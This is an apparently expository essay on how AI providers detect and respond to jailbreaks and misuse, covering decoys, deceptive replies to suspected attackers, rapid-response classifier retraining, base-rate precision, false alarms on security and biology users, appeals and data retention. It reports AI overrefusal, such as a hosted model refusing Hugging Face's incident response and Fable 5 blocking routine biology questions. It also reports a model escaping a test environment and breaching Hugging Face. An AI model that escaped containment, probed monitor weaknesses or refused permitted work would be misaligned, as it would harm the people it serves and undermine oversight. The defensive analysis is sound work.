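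But an honest user can't distinguish a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so they may build on it. They also won't report a false alarm they don't know about, which makes it harder for the provider to check its own error rate. The secrecy may not work against serious opponents either. A company that trains language models tests its code and would probably notice that Fable's advice was poor, so the users most likely to be fooled are those who trust the model enough not to check.

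Some of the anger was about the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the visible version but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal, and others objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research. The reaction is therefore an imperfect measure of how users feel about silent safeguards.

A sensible compromise is to tell users that a safeguard has intervened and roughly what it concerns, but keep the score and the exact rule private. Fable models now do something close to this, showing a notice and a label naming the model that answered. But some of the feedback problem remains. Anthropic tells users that editing an earlier message before retrying often helps, and this advice is as useful to Daniel as it is to Priya. Delay is easier to justify for suspensions and bans, since the provider can use the time for human review and doesn't mislead anyone while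 it waits.

### Decoy servers

An attacker who probes a decoy, or honeypot, learns only about a system that nobody uses. Between October 2025 and January 2026, GreyNoise ran honeypots that imitated open Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions. Ordinary customers have no reason to contact such a server, so monitoring a honeypot produces far fewer false alarms than monitoring a public chatbot.

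GreyNoise found two campaigns in the data. The first tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, which would reveal a security flaw. It ran for the whole period and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same network fingerprint. GreyNoise concluded that the senders were probably security researchers or bug-bounty hunters, because they confirmed their findings with a service that such researchers commonly use. The shared fingerprint suggests the senders used the same tool, but it is weaker evidence that they were one group, since many people use the popular scanners.

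The second campaign was the search for misconfigured relays that Zenity also described. It began on 28 December, and its 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total, came from two addresses. The senders tried more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family, and asked harmless questions such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise attributed the campaign to a professional threat actor building a list of targets.

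The best evidence for that conclusion is the history of the two addresses, which GreyNoise had already seen in attempts to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities. This isn't conclusive, because hosting companies rent the same address to different customers over time. GreyNoise also argues that 80,000 requests represent an investment, but this is less convincing. The two addresses together averaged about five sessions a minute over eleven days, which one cheap server could manage. The questions show only that somebody wanted to find working relays, perhaps to resell access, steal data or publish a survey.

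Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes later decoys that imitated Ollama and three other kinds of AI software. These honeypots attract people who scan the internet for open servers. An attacker who wants to misuse ChatGPT or Claude uses the real service, as millions of honest customers do. To use a decoy there, the provider has to decide which users to send to it, and again risks deceiving honest people.

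### Misleading answers

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives suspected attackers misleading answers instead of refusals. One component delays its replies and keeps them vague. Another writes answers that look promising but contain nothing the attacker can use. A third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the others and increases the deception as suspicion grows.

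They tested it on 100 attack conversations, each with three to ten turns, against four models that were already old. For each model, the table compares it with the best of four other defences.

| Model | Attack success, best other defence | Attack success, HoneyTrap | Attacks that HoneyTrap misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
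| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

The improvement on the first two models is five or six conversations in a hundred, so chance may explain part of it. Language models judged which replies were misleading, so the figures in the last column don't show whether a human attacker would have believed the replies. The deception also reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 20%.

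The main objection is that such a system also deceives honest users it wrongly flags as suspicious. Li and colleagues tested 100 harmless conversations and found that the models stayed helpful, but these were everyday tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. A better test would have included people like Priya. In one demonstration, the system's estimate that a user was malicious rose from 9% to 55% over three questions about whether politicians were fit for office, all of which a student of political history could have asked.

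A wrongly refused user at least knows to look elsewhere, but if the system misled Priya, she might spend the night following useless instructions for recovering the clinic's files. Giving misleading answers therefore seems to require at least as much evidence as a ban. With that much evidence, a ban is usually the simpler choice, unless the provider has a good reason to keep studying the attacker.

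*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes a milder approach, in which the main model gives its normal safe answer and a separate "bait model" adds an ambiguous reply and a follow-up question designed to reveal what the user wants. The user's answer could expose an attacker, but it could also clear an honest user like Priya, who would explain about the clinic. The paper includes no large-scale measurements, so the effect of this approach is unknown.

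Developers can also build the decoy into the model. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) trains models so that a successful jailbreak is more likely to produce something of little practical use. This reduced the attack success rate by about 12 percentage points on average, or 20% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 60% to 48%. Defenders don't have to decide which accounts are suspicious, but nearly half the attacks still worked. The paper warns that stronger defences can create a false sense of security.

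### Learning from a single example

All these responses deal with one attacker at a time. To protect the service against the next one, the provider has to update its safeguards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers should put more effort into these updates, because attackers had publicly broken even the best fixed defences within hours of release. The paper proposed watching for new jailbreaks and, after seeing only a few examples of one, blocking the whole family of similar attacks.

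To test the idea, they took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model make up to 1,000 attempts per strategy to generate variants aimed at different harmful tasks. They then retrained a safeguard classifier on the examples, the variants and ordinary users' prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same. Attack success fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen.

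Including the full set of variants in the retraining cut the share of attacks that the classifier let through from about 12% to 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also tried blocking prompts that matched certain text patterns. This worked well against the original strategies but much less well against altered ones, as one might expect of a rule that depends on exact wording.

Rapid response can't prevent the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider would discover it afterwards. The method is therefore best for misuse that takes many requests, such as writing and testing ransomware, and much less suitable where a single answer could cause a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the response works may design new strategies to get around it.

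### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) asked in *JailbreaksOverTime* whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks without people labelling new examples. They collected 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks from ten months of 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations, but most of the jailbreaks were partly simulated. For about 3,000 of them, the researchers drew at random from a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked, favouring those with many or rapidly rising votes, and added a harmful question to each. Most of the others came from online forums.

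The researchers trained a detector on the first month's data, which humans had labelled. Each week the detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on those classifications as if they were all correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this retraining reduced the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on human labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A detector that recognises this week's attacks can usually label next week's slightly different ones correctly and learn from them. The data may have made the task easier than on a live service, since the 3,000 website jailbreaks were just 76 originals repeated with different questions attached. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

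A detector trained on its own labels risks repeating its mistakes. If it misses a new kind of jailbreak, it labels the attack as harmless, and the next version learns to do the same. The results show that this method depends heavily on a good initial detector and frequent retraining.

| Initial human labels and retraining | False-positive rate | Recall, never retrained | Recall, own labels | Recall, human labels |
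|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One month, weekly, final layer only | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the third row, retraining the detector on its own labels barely improved it. In the last row, the researchers retrained only a small final part of the model to save computation, and the detector did slightly worse than one they hadn't retrained. Human labels kept recall above 99% in every case, so even a modest amount of human labelling may be worth paying for.

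Piet and colleagues designed a separate method, active monitoring, to find jailbreaks unlike any the detector has seen. It recognises them by their effect instead of their wording:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's responses and picks out harmful ones.
2. A language model separates the harmful question in the user's prompt from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful questions into that text, one at a time, and sends them to a small model. If the responses cover at least five different kinds of harm, the text is probably a general-purpose jailbreak.

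At a false-positive rate of 1%, this caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, but on two automated attacks missing from the training data, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, compared with 10% and 14% for the detector. A false-positive rate of 1% is probably too high for automatic retraining, so Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for human analysts, whose labels could then correct the detector's blind spots.

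### Updating a deployed safeguard

Later systems differ mainly in how they find new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when it sees unusual inputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can miss a harmful request in ordinary language. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches for newly published collections of jailbreaks and adds popular ones to its knowledge base without human involvement. It can learn from attacks on other companies' systems, but a collection's popularity is only a rough guide to whether its labels are right.

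Ming and colleagues describe a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Human staff confirm each new threat before the system acts on it. For new jailbreak techniques, they gather at least 30 examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, the system also groups conversations unlike anything in its training data, and staff review any group of at least 30. The minimum group size is a sensible guard against noise, but a rare kind of misuse may never reach it.

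Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. When the threat was help with gambling, the harmless examples included requests for material that discourages gambling. Otherwise the classifier could have scored well by blocking every request about gambling.

Ming and colleagues also found that a detector facing an unfamiliar threat tends to either block far too much or let nearly everything through. Retraining it on its own verdicts could easily reinforce this bias. Their system instead takes the labels from elsewhere, runs the current detector on the new examples, and then puts more weight on the kind of example, harmful or harmless, that the detector gets wrong more often.

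An update took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. This is encouraging evidence that rapid response works outside the laboratory, though an automated attack can still do considerable damage in a day.

Updates can also make a safeguard less strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then released a more precise classifier in August 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained it. The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The update took several weeks, much longer than Sangfor's updates. The slower pace seems reasonable, because a mistake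 in loosening a biology safeguard could do far more harm than a few more weeks of unnecessary downgrades.

### Bug bounties and shared examples

With a bug bounty, a provider can find and fix weaknesses before anyone else uses them, whereas waiting for attackers to supply new examples means letting some attacks succeed first. Peng and colleagues suggest that such programmes could help providers discover jailbreaks in time. They also recommend monitoring for jailbreaks, which they expect to work best if most people who discover them are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. A bounty that rewards only elegant, general jailbreaks might miss the dull but effective methods criminals use.

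Bounty reports also come with reliable labels. The provider knows that the hunter was attacking and what they were trying to achieve, which it may never learn about Daniel. If hunters register their accounts, the provider can also exempt those accounts from bans, as with the accounts in UK AISI's tests, and use the hunters' failed attempts as labelled examples for its stateful monitor.

Companies can also learn from one another's attackers. When Peng and colleagues tried six attack strategies on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, 17 of the 18 combinations had at least some success. A jailbreak that one company discovers is therefore likely to matter to its competitors. Knowing about it will probably stay useful to them for longer than knowing an attacker's network address, which the attacker can change in minutes.

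But a shared jailbreak is also a working attack. If it leaks before every recipient has updated its classifier, sharing it has helped the attackers. The example may also contain a customer's private text. To reduce both risks, the company that found the jailbreak can remove the customer's text and share the rest first with a small group of security teams. Those teams can generate their own variants and retrain their classifiers before the example goes to anyone else.

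## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare attacks

Each update to a safeguard changes both how many attacks it stops and how many harmless conversations it disrupts. Attacks are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a monitor with a very low false-positive rate can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. How often its flags are right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is attacks.

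### From error rates to precision

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are reconnaissance. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 80 of the 100 reconnaissance conversations, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 80 out of about 10,080, or 0.8%.

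Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Of all conversations, a share πr are attacks that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless conversations that it flags. Dividing the first share by the total gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, 1 − π is almost exactly 1, so precision depends on how πr compares with f. In the example, πr is 8 in a million and f is 1,000 in a million. To reach 50% precision, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate f to about 8 in a million, so that it equals πr.

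Improving recall to 100%, so that the monitor caught all 100 attacks, would raise its precision only from 0.8% to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% instead would raise precision to 7.4%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that looks for intruders in computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

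Axelsson's imaginary network writes a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% has a smaller effect, since 58% of alarms would still be real at the 1 in 100,000 rate. Axelsson assumed these traffic figures instead of measuring them, but the result holds wherever attacks are rare.

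People also stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and ships have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In the AI example, more than 99% of flags are false. Reviewing a day's flags at two minutes each would take 336 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts, to find 80 attacks. Attackers can also try to provoke false alarms so that staff trust the monitor even less.

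The precision a provider needs depends on how it responds to a flag. If it only refuses the request, it interrupts one harmless conversation in a thousand, and most users will never notice. If it suspends an account for every flag, it makes about 125 mistaken suspensions for each correct one.

A provider can't look up the base rate either. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 attacks on average, so staff who read the sample would probably find none. The provider has to estimate the rate from the attacks it catches, which leaves out the ones it misses.

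### Adding a second check

A provider can greatly improve precision by checking each flag again. Suppose a second monitor keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 72 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations, for a precision of 42%. One person could review the day's 172 flags in under six hours. Recall falls because the second monitor drops eight real attacks, and it cannot recover the 20 that the first one missed.

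The calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the first one flagged than any other harmless conversation. This is often untrue, because monitors that read the same text tend to react to the same things. Harmless security questions are likely to trigger both, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of them in Google's tests.

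If most of the first monitor's false flags came from people asking about security, a second monitor might keep 14% of them instead of 1%. That would leave 1,400 false flags and 72 true ones, a precision of 4.9%. In the worst case, the second monitor would keep all 10,000 false flags. Precision would then be 0.7%, slightly lower than with no second monitor, because the second monitor would have removed eight real attacks and no false flags.

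A provider should therefore measure the second monitor's errors on the harmless conversations that the first one flags, rather than on ordinary traffic. It can also choose a second check that uses different evidence, such as the account's history. A human reviewer may help less than expected if they see a high score, such as 0.97, before reading the conversation.

### Requests, conversations and accounts

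A false-positive rate means little without its unit. If a monitor wrongly flags a share q of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of n requests at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of requests would flag about 2% of harmless conversations with 20 requests each. In the example of 10 million harmless conversations a day, that is about 200,000 flagged, compared with 10,000 if the error rate were 0.1% per conversation. Brown and colleagues counted errors per conversation, and their rate of 1.47% would mean about 147,000.

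Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 2 million accounts, averaging about five each, while ten attackers hold ten conversations each. If the provider flags every account with at least one flagged conversation, it will almost certainly catch all ten attackers. But it could also flag nearly 10,000 harmless accounts, so with the same monitor and traffic, precision would be about 0.1% per account, compared with 0.8% per conversation.

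Requiring three flagged conversations before flagging an account would almost eliminate false alarms if the monitor's mistakes were independent of one another. A harmless account would then collect three false flags in five conversations about once in 100 million cases.

But false flags are not spread randomly across accounts. Suppose 10,000 of the accounts belong to people who work in computer security, and the monitor wrongly flags 14% of their conversations. About 220 of them would reach three flags on a given day. The provider would flag those 220 along with the ten attackers, for a precision of about 4%. Over 20 working days, more than a third of the security professionals would reach three flags on at least one day. The definition of the unit should therefore also include the period over which the provider counts flags.

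OpenAI has used a similar rule for rerouting requests in its coding tool, Codex. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), repeated flags can extend the rerouting from single requests to the whole account. Such a rule treats repetition as evidence of an attack, but someone who does the same legitimate work every day will also produce repeated flags.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the problem user by user. Acting on every signal is costly because so few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. An AI provider could apply this by watching a flagged account for longer before suspending it. That would suit a slow jailbreak search better than a request where one answer could do serious harm.

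Axelsson also pointed out that recall is difficult to measure because a tester has to decide how much data a detector may examine before an attack counts as missed. If the monitor first flags Daniel on his fortieth request, it has missed 39 requests but caught his account. A company could truthfully report very different recall figures for the same evening, depending on whether it counts requests or accounts.

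### What an average score hides

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

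AUROC averages a detector's detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but no large service could use most of that range. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of it, so a detector could catch no attacks at those rates and still score 0.99.

Tehabsim and colleagues designed their November 2026 study around this problem. They tested four detectors that read signals inside a model and a simpler one that measures how improbable the text is. They ran each detector on four chat models against twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set thresholds using either 200 curated instructions or about 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, then measured false alarms on separate collections of 500 prompts.

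With thresholds set on the curated instructions, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded their 5% target for false alarms on one collection of real prompts. Chance could explain some of this, since a threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but most detectors exceeded their targets by more than chance would allow. In the one detector tested with thresholds set on an equally small set of real prompts, those thresholds controlled false alarms better, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number.

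They then set the thresholds on real prompts and measured recall. The table shows recall for two of the detectors, averaged over the twelve families. MTK compares a prompt with stored harmless and harmful examples at each layer of the model, while the linear probe is a small classifier like the one in Anthropic's cascade.

| Model | Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% target | Recall at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
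| Llama 2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | MTK | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | MTK | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |
| Vicuna | Linear probe | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama 3 and Mistral, MTK has the higher AUROC, but the probe catches roughly twice as many attacks at the 1% false-alarm target. A provider that needs to meet that target would pick the worse detector if it chose by AUROC. At that target, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

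Averages over attack families also hide gaps in detection. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family but caught only 11.4% of its attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. When the false-positive rate was 7.6%, it caught all of them. The missed attacks had scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch them.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to close such gaps by replacing a third of one large group of MTK's stored harmful examples with ones that resembled the attacks it was missing. On Llama 3, recall for that family of attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both figures. Retraining a safeguard on the latest jailbreak could have similar side effects, so a provider should retest it on older attacks and harmless traffic each time.

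The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detectors. The results measure how many attack prompts the detectors caught, not how much harm they prevented. The researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of practical harm.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 100,000 false flags a day in the worked example. Reaching 50% precision would require a rate of 8 in a million, which is hard to test for. A provider would have to run the monitor on about 375,000 harmless conversations without a false flag to be 95% confident of meeting that target. Only someone with access to a large service's traffic can do that, so outsiders would find it difficult to check a provider's figures.

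### Harmless users who trigger alarms

Security professionals' work can look like an attack, and classifiers block some of it intentionally and some by mistake. According to Anthropic's published list, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking. They should allow debugging, incident response and malware analysis, and Anthropic regards blocks on that work as likely false positives.

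The company might therefore not count flagging an honest, authorised penetration tester as a false positive. A reader comparing two providers' false-positive rates first needs to know which requests each provider regards as harmless.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, a practice its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak gets slightly past the classifier, the attacker should reach only the low-risk requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more false alarms so that it could release the model for other uses.

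Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier may therefore have improved security little despite the extra false alarms, though it probably helped return the model to service.

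Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A technique that lets attackers do nothing they couldn't already do with their existing tools scores 0, however cleverly it gets past the classifier. If governments and companies accepted such a scale, a provider could fix a minor jailbreak at its own pace instead of hurriedly tightening a safeguard for everyone.

The blocks can stop people from securing their own systems. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gives an engineer's account of one case. Claude Code found a simple flaw in a product the engineer was responsible for, and then a safeguard interrupted the work. Applying for an exemption from the safeguard meant waiting several business days, providing an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry customer's account, but the wait alone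 would rule out the process in an emergency.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes such an emergency. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that attackers avoid such delays because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. His argument is strongest for tasks that downloadable models do well, since a refusal by the hosted model then delays the defender and does little to hinder the attacker.

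Biology researchers had more trouble with Fable 5 because it initially blocked their subject. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. A small pseudonymous test at seconds0.pages.dev found that Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of its high-school biology questions but only 73% of its virology questions. This suggests that the classifier was reacting more to biology as a subject than to danger. The safeguards blocked none of the test's 15 computer security questions, but with so few questions the true block rate could still have been as high as 18%.

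The complaints went beyond biology. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model refused to answer harmless questions. Goldman quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

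The problem also returned with later models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a laboratory method removes human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four downloadable models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best downloadable models' answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. Refusing this question therefore withheld very little, though one question and one judge can't establish which model is better.

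Safeguards also cause problems for people who test models. Some testers send real attacks to find jailbreaks that the provider can then fix, so their requests look like an attacker's. Others only want to measure how capable a model is. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one set of tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score measures the performance customers get rather than Fable 5's own capability.

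Novelists may look suspicious for a different reason. A crime writer might explain the plot in the first message and then ask several blunt questions about poisons. A monitor that scores each message separately would not take the explanation into account, although an attacker could also invent a plot.

If a thief uses someone's account for an attack, the flag is correct, but the provider may punish the account's owner instead of the thief. The provider would count the flag as a true positive, so even perfect precision would not protect the owner. In the case of the stolen API keys, banning the customer would have cut off a company that had already suffered a theft. Cancelling a stolen key and warning its owner would stop attacks through that key with much less harm.

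Sometimes a provider can't tell whether it has made a mistake, even after investigating. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic was not certain whether the working scientists it had blocked intended any harm. Anthropic still had grounds to act because the scientists had got round its regional restrictions, but neither "true positive" nor "false positive" clearly describes the case.

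### Appeals and protection for testers

An appeal adds evidence the monitors did not have, since the user can explain the work and perhaps prove it. Suppose the provider suspended the accounts behind all 172 flags that survived the second check, each from a different user, and everyone appealed. If the reviewers restored 90% of the harmless users and were deceived by 10% of the attackers, about ten harmless users and 65 attackers would remain suspended. Precision would rise from 42% to about 87%. But the 90 harmless users whose accounts were restored would have lost access while they waited, so reviewing appeals quickly matters almost as much as reviewing them accurately.

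In October 2026 OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), the researcher had been using the service to study the software in their own Samsung television. The account held about $500 in credit. An OpenAI employee then said publicly that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering, and that such blocks were mostly accidents because the boundary was hard to draw. Eleven days after the closure, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the researcher's access.

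The researcher was well known and the ban had caused an argument online, so a less prominent customer might have waited longer. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports that in November users complained of sudden bans and of appeals that OpenAI rejected within minutes. One said they belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists. Nobody has verified these complaints, and some of the users may have broken the rules. But such quick rejections suggest that OpenAI reran an automated check, which would probably repeat any mistake.

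A fair appeals process would assign the appeal to someone who had not made the original decision, and tell the user roughly which activity had caused the suspension. It would also preserve the user's files and credit until the decision was final. The provider can use successful appeals as labelled examples of false alarms, but they are not a random sample, because many honest users give up and some attackers appeal.

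People who test safeguards in good faith need permission in advance. If a monitor flags them, they can't truthfully say in an appeal that it was wrong, because they did try to jailbreak the model. Researchers have proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for them. The legal part is a promise by the company not to sue people who follow its rules for testing and reporting. The technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to restore them quickly. The technical promise may matter more, because a provider can close an account much more easily than it can win a lawsuit.

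In 2022 the US Justice Department also gave testers some protection by telling federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing or banning a tester. It also concerns security flaws, so it is less clear how it applies to somebody who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous text without breaking into anything.

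Anthropic now accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. A reporting channel helps testers only after they have found something, and by then the provider may already have suspended them for failed attempts. Letting testers register their accounts beforehand would solve this for those the provider accepts. Independent researchers would still depend on the goodwill of the company they wanted to examine, unless an outside body decided who qualified. Any such scheme also has to limit what testers may do with a successful jailbreak, or an attacker could register and claim the same protection.

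## Privacy and the retention of conversations

A provider can connect what Daniel sent on Tuesday with what he sent on Monday only if it still has some record of Monday's messages. Many organisations can't let a supplier keep such a record. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain confidential safety reports. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that takes on another supplier of this kind has to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Priya's clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the files she pastes into the chat could include patients' names.

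Storing something less revealing than the text of a conversation protects privacy only partly. Embeddings would let a stateful monitor group related requests, but in 2023 Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Classifier scores reveal much less but are also much less useful to an analyst. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. A provider that wants to link requests therefore has to decide what to store and who should hold it.

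### What providers keep under zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for most API requests for up to 30 days. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps prompts and responses out of these logs, but customers must apply for it and get OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover features that depend on saved data, such as uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning. For features it does cover, OpenAI may still keep encrypted intermediate results from the model's calculations for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster.

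Child-abuse images are a separate exception. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI scans the images and files that customers upload to its main services. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for human review, regardless of the customer's retention terms. A reviewer could therefore see a paediatrician's clinical photograph that the classifier flagged by mistake.

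Anthropic's ZDR arrangements also have exceptions. They allow it to store text where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. From those results, it could still notice that an account had triggered a classifier dozens of times in one evening, but an analyst would have no text to help them tell whether the account belonged to Daniel or Priya.

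### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted to use its most capable models, the Mythos models and the Fable models, which are Mythos models with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to every prompt and response, on every platform that offers them. Customers with zero data retention agreements could keep them for other models.

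Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as a jailbreak search that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more elaborate case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacking about 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

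By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. These limits are sensible, but they protect security researchers less than most users, because monitors often mistake researchers for attackers. Reviewers are therefore more likely to read researchers' conversations, and Anthropic is more likely to keep them longer.

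Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report from mid-August in which Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that looks for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem, but not about whether the provider needed to hold the text.

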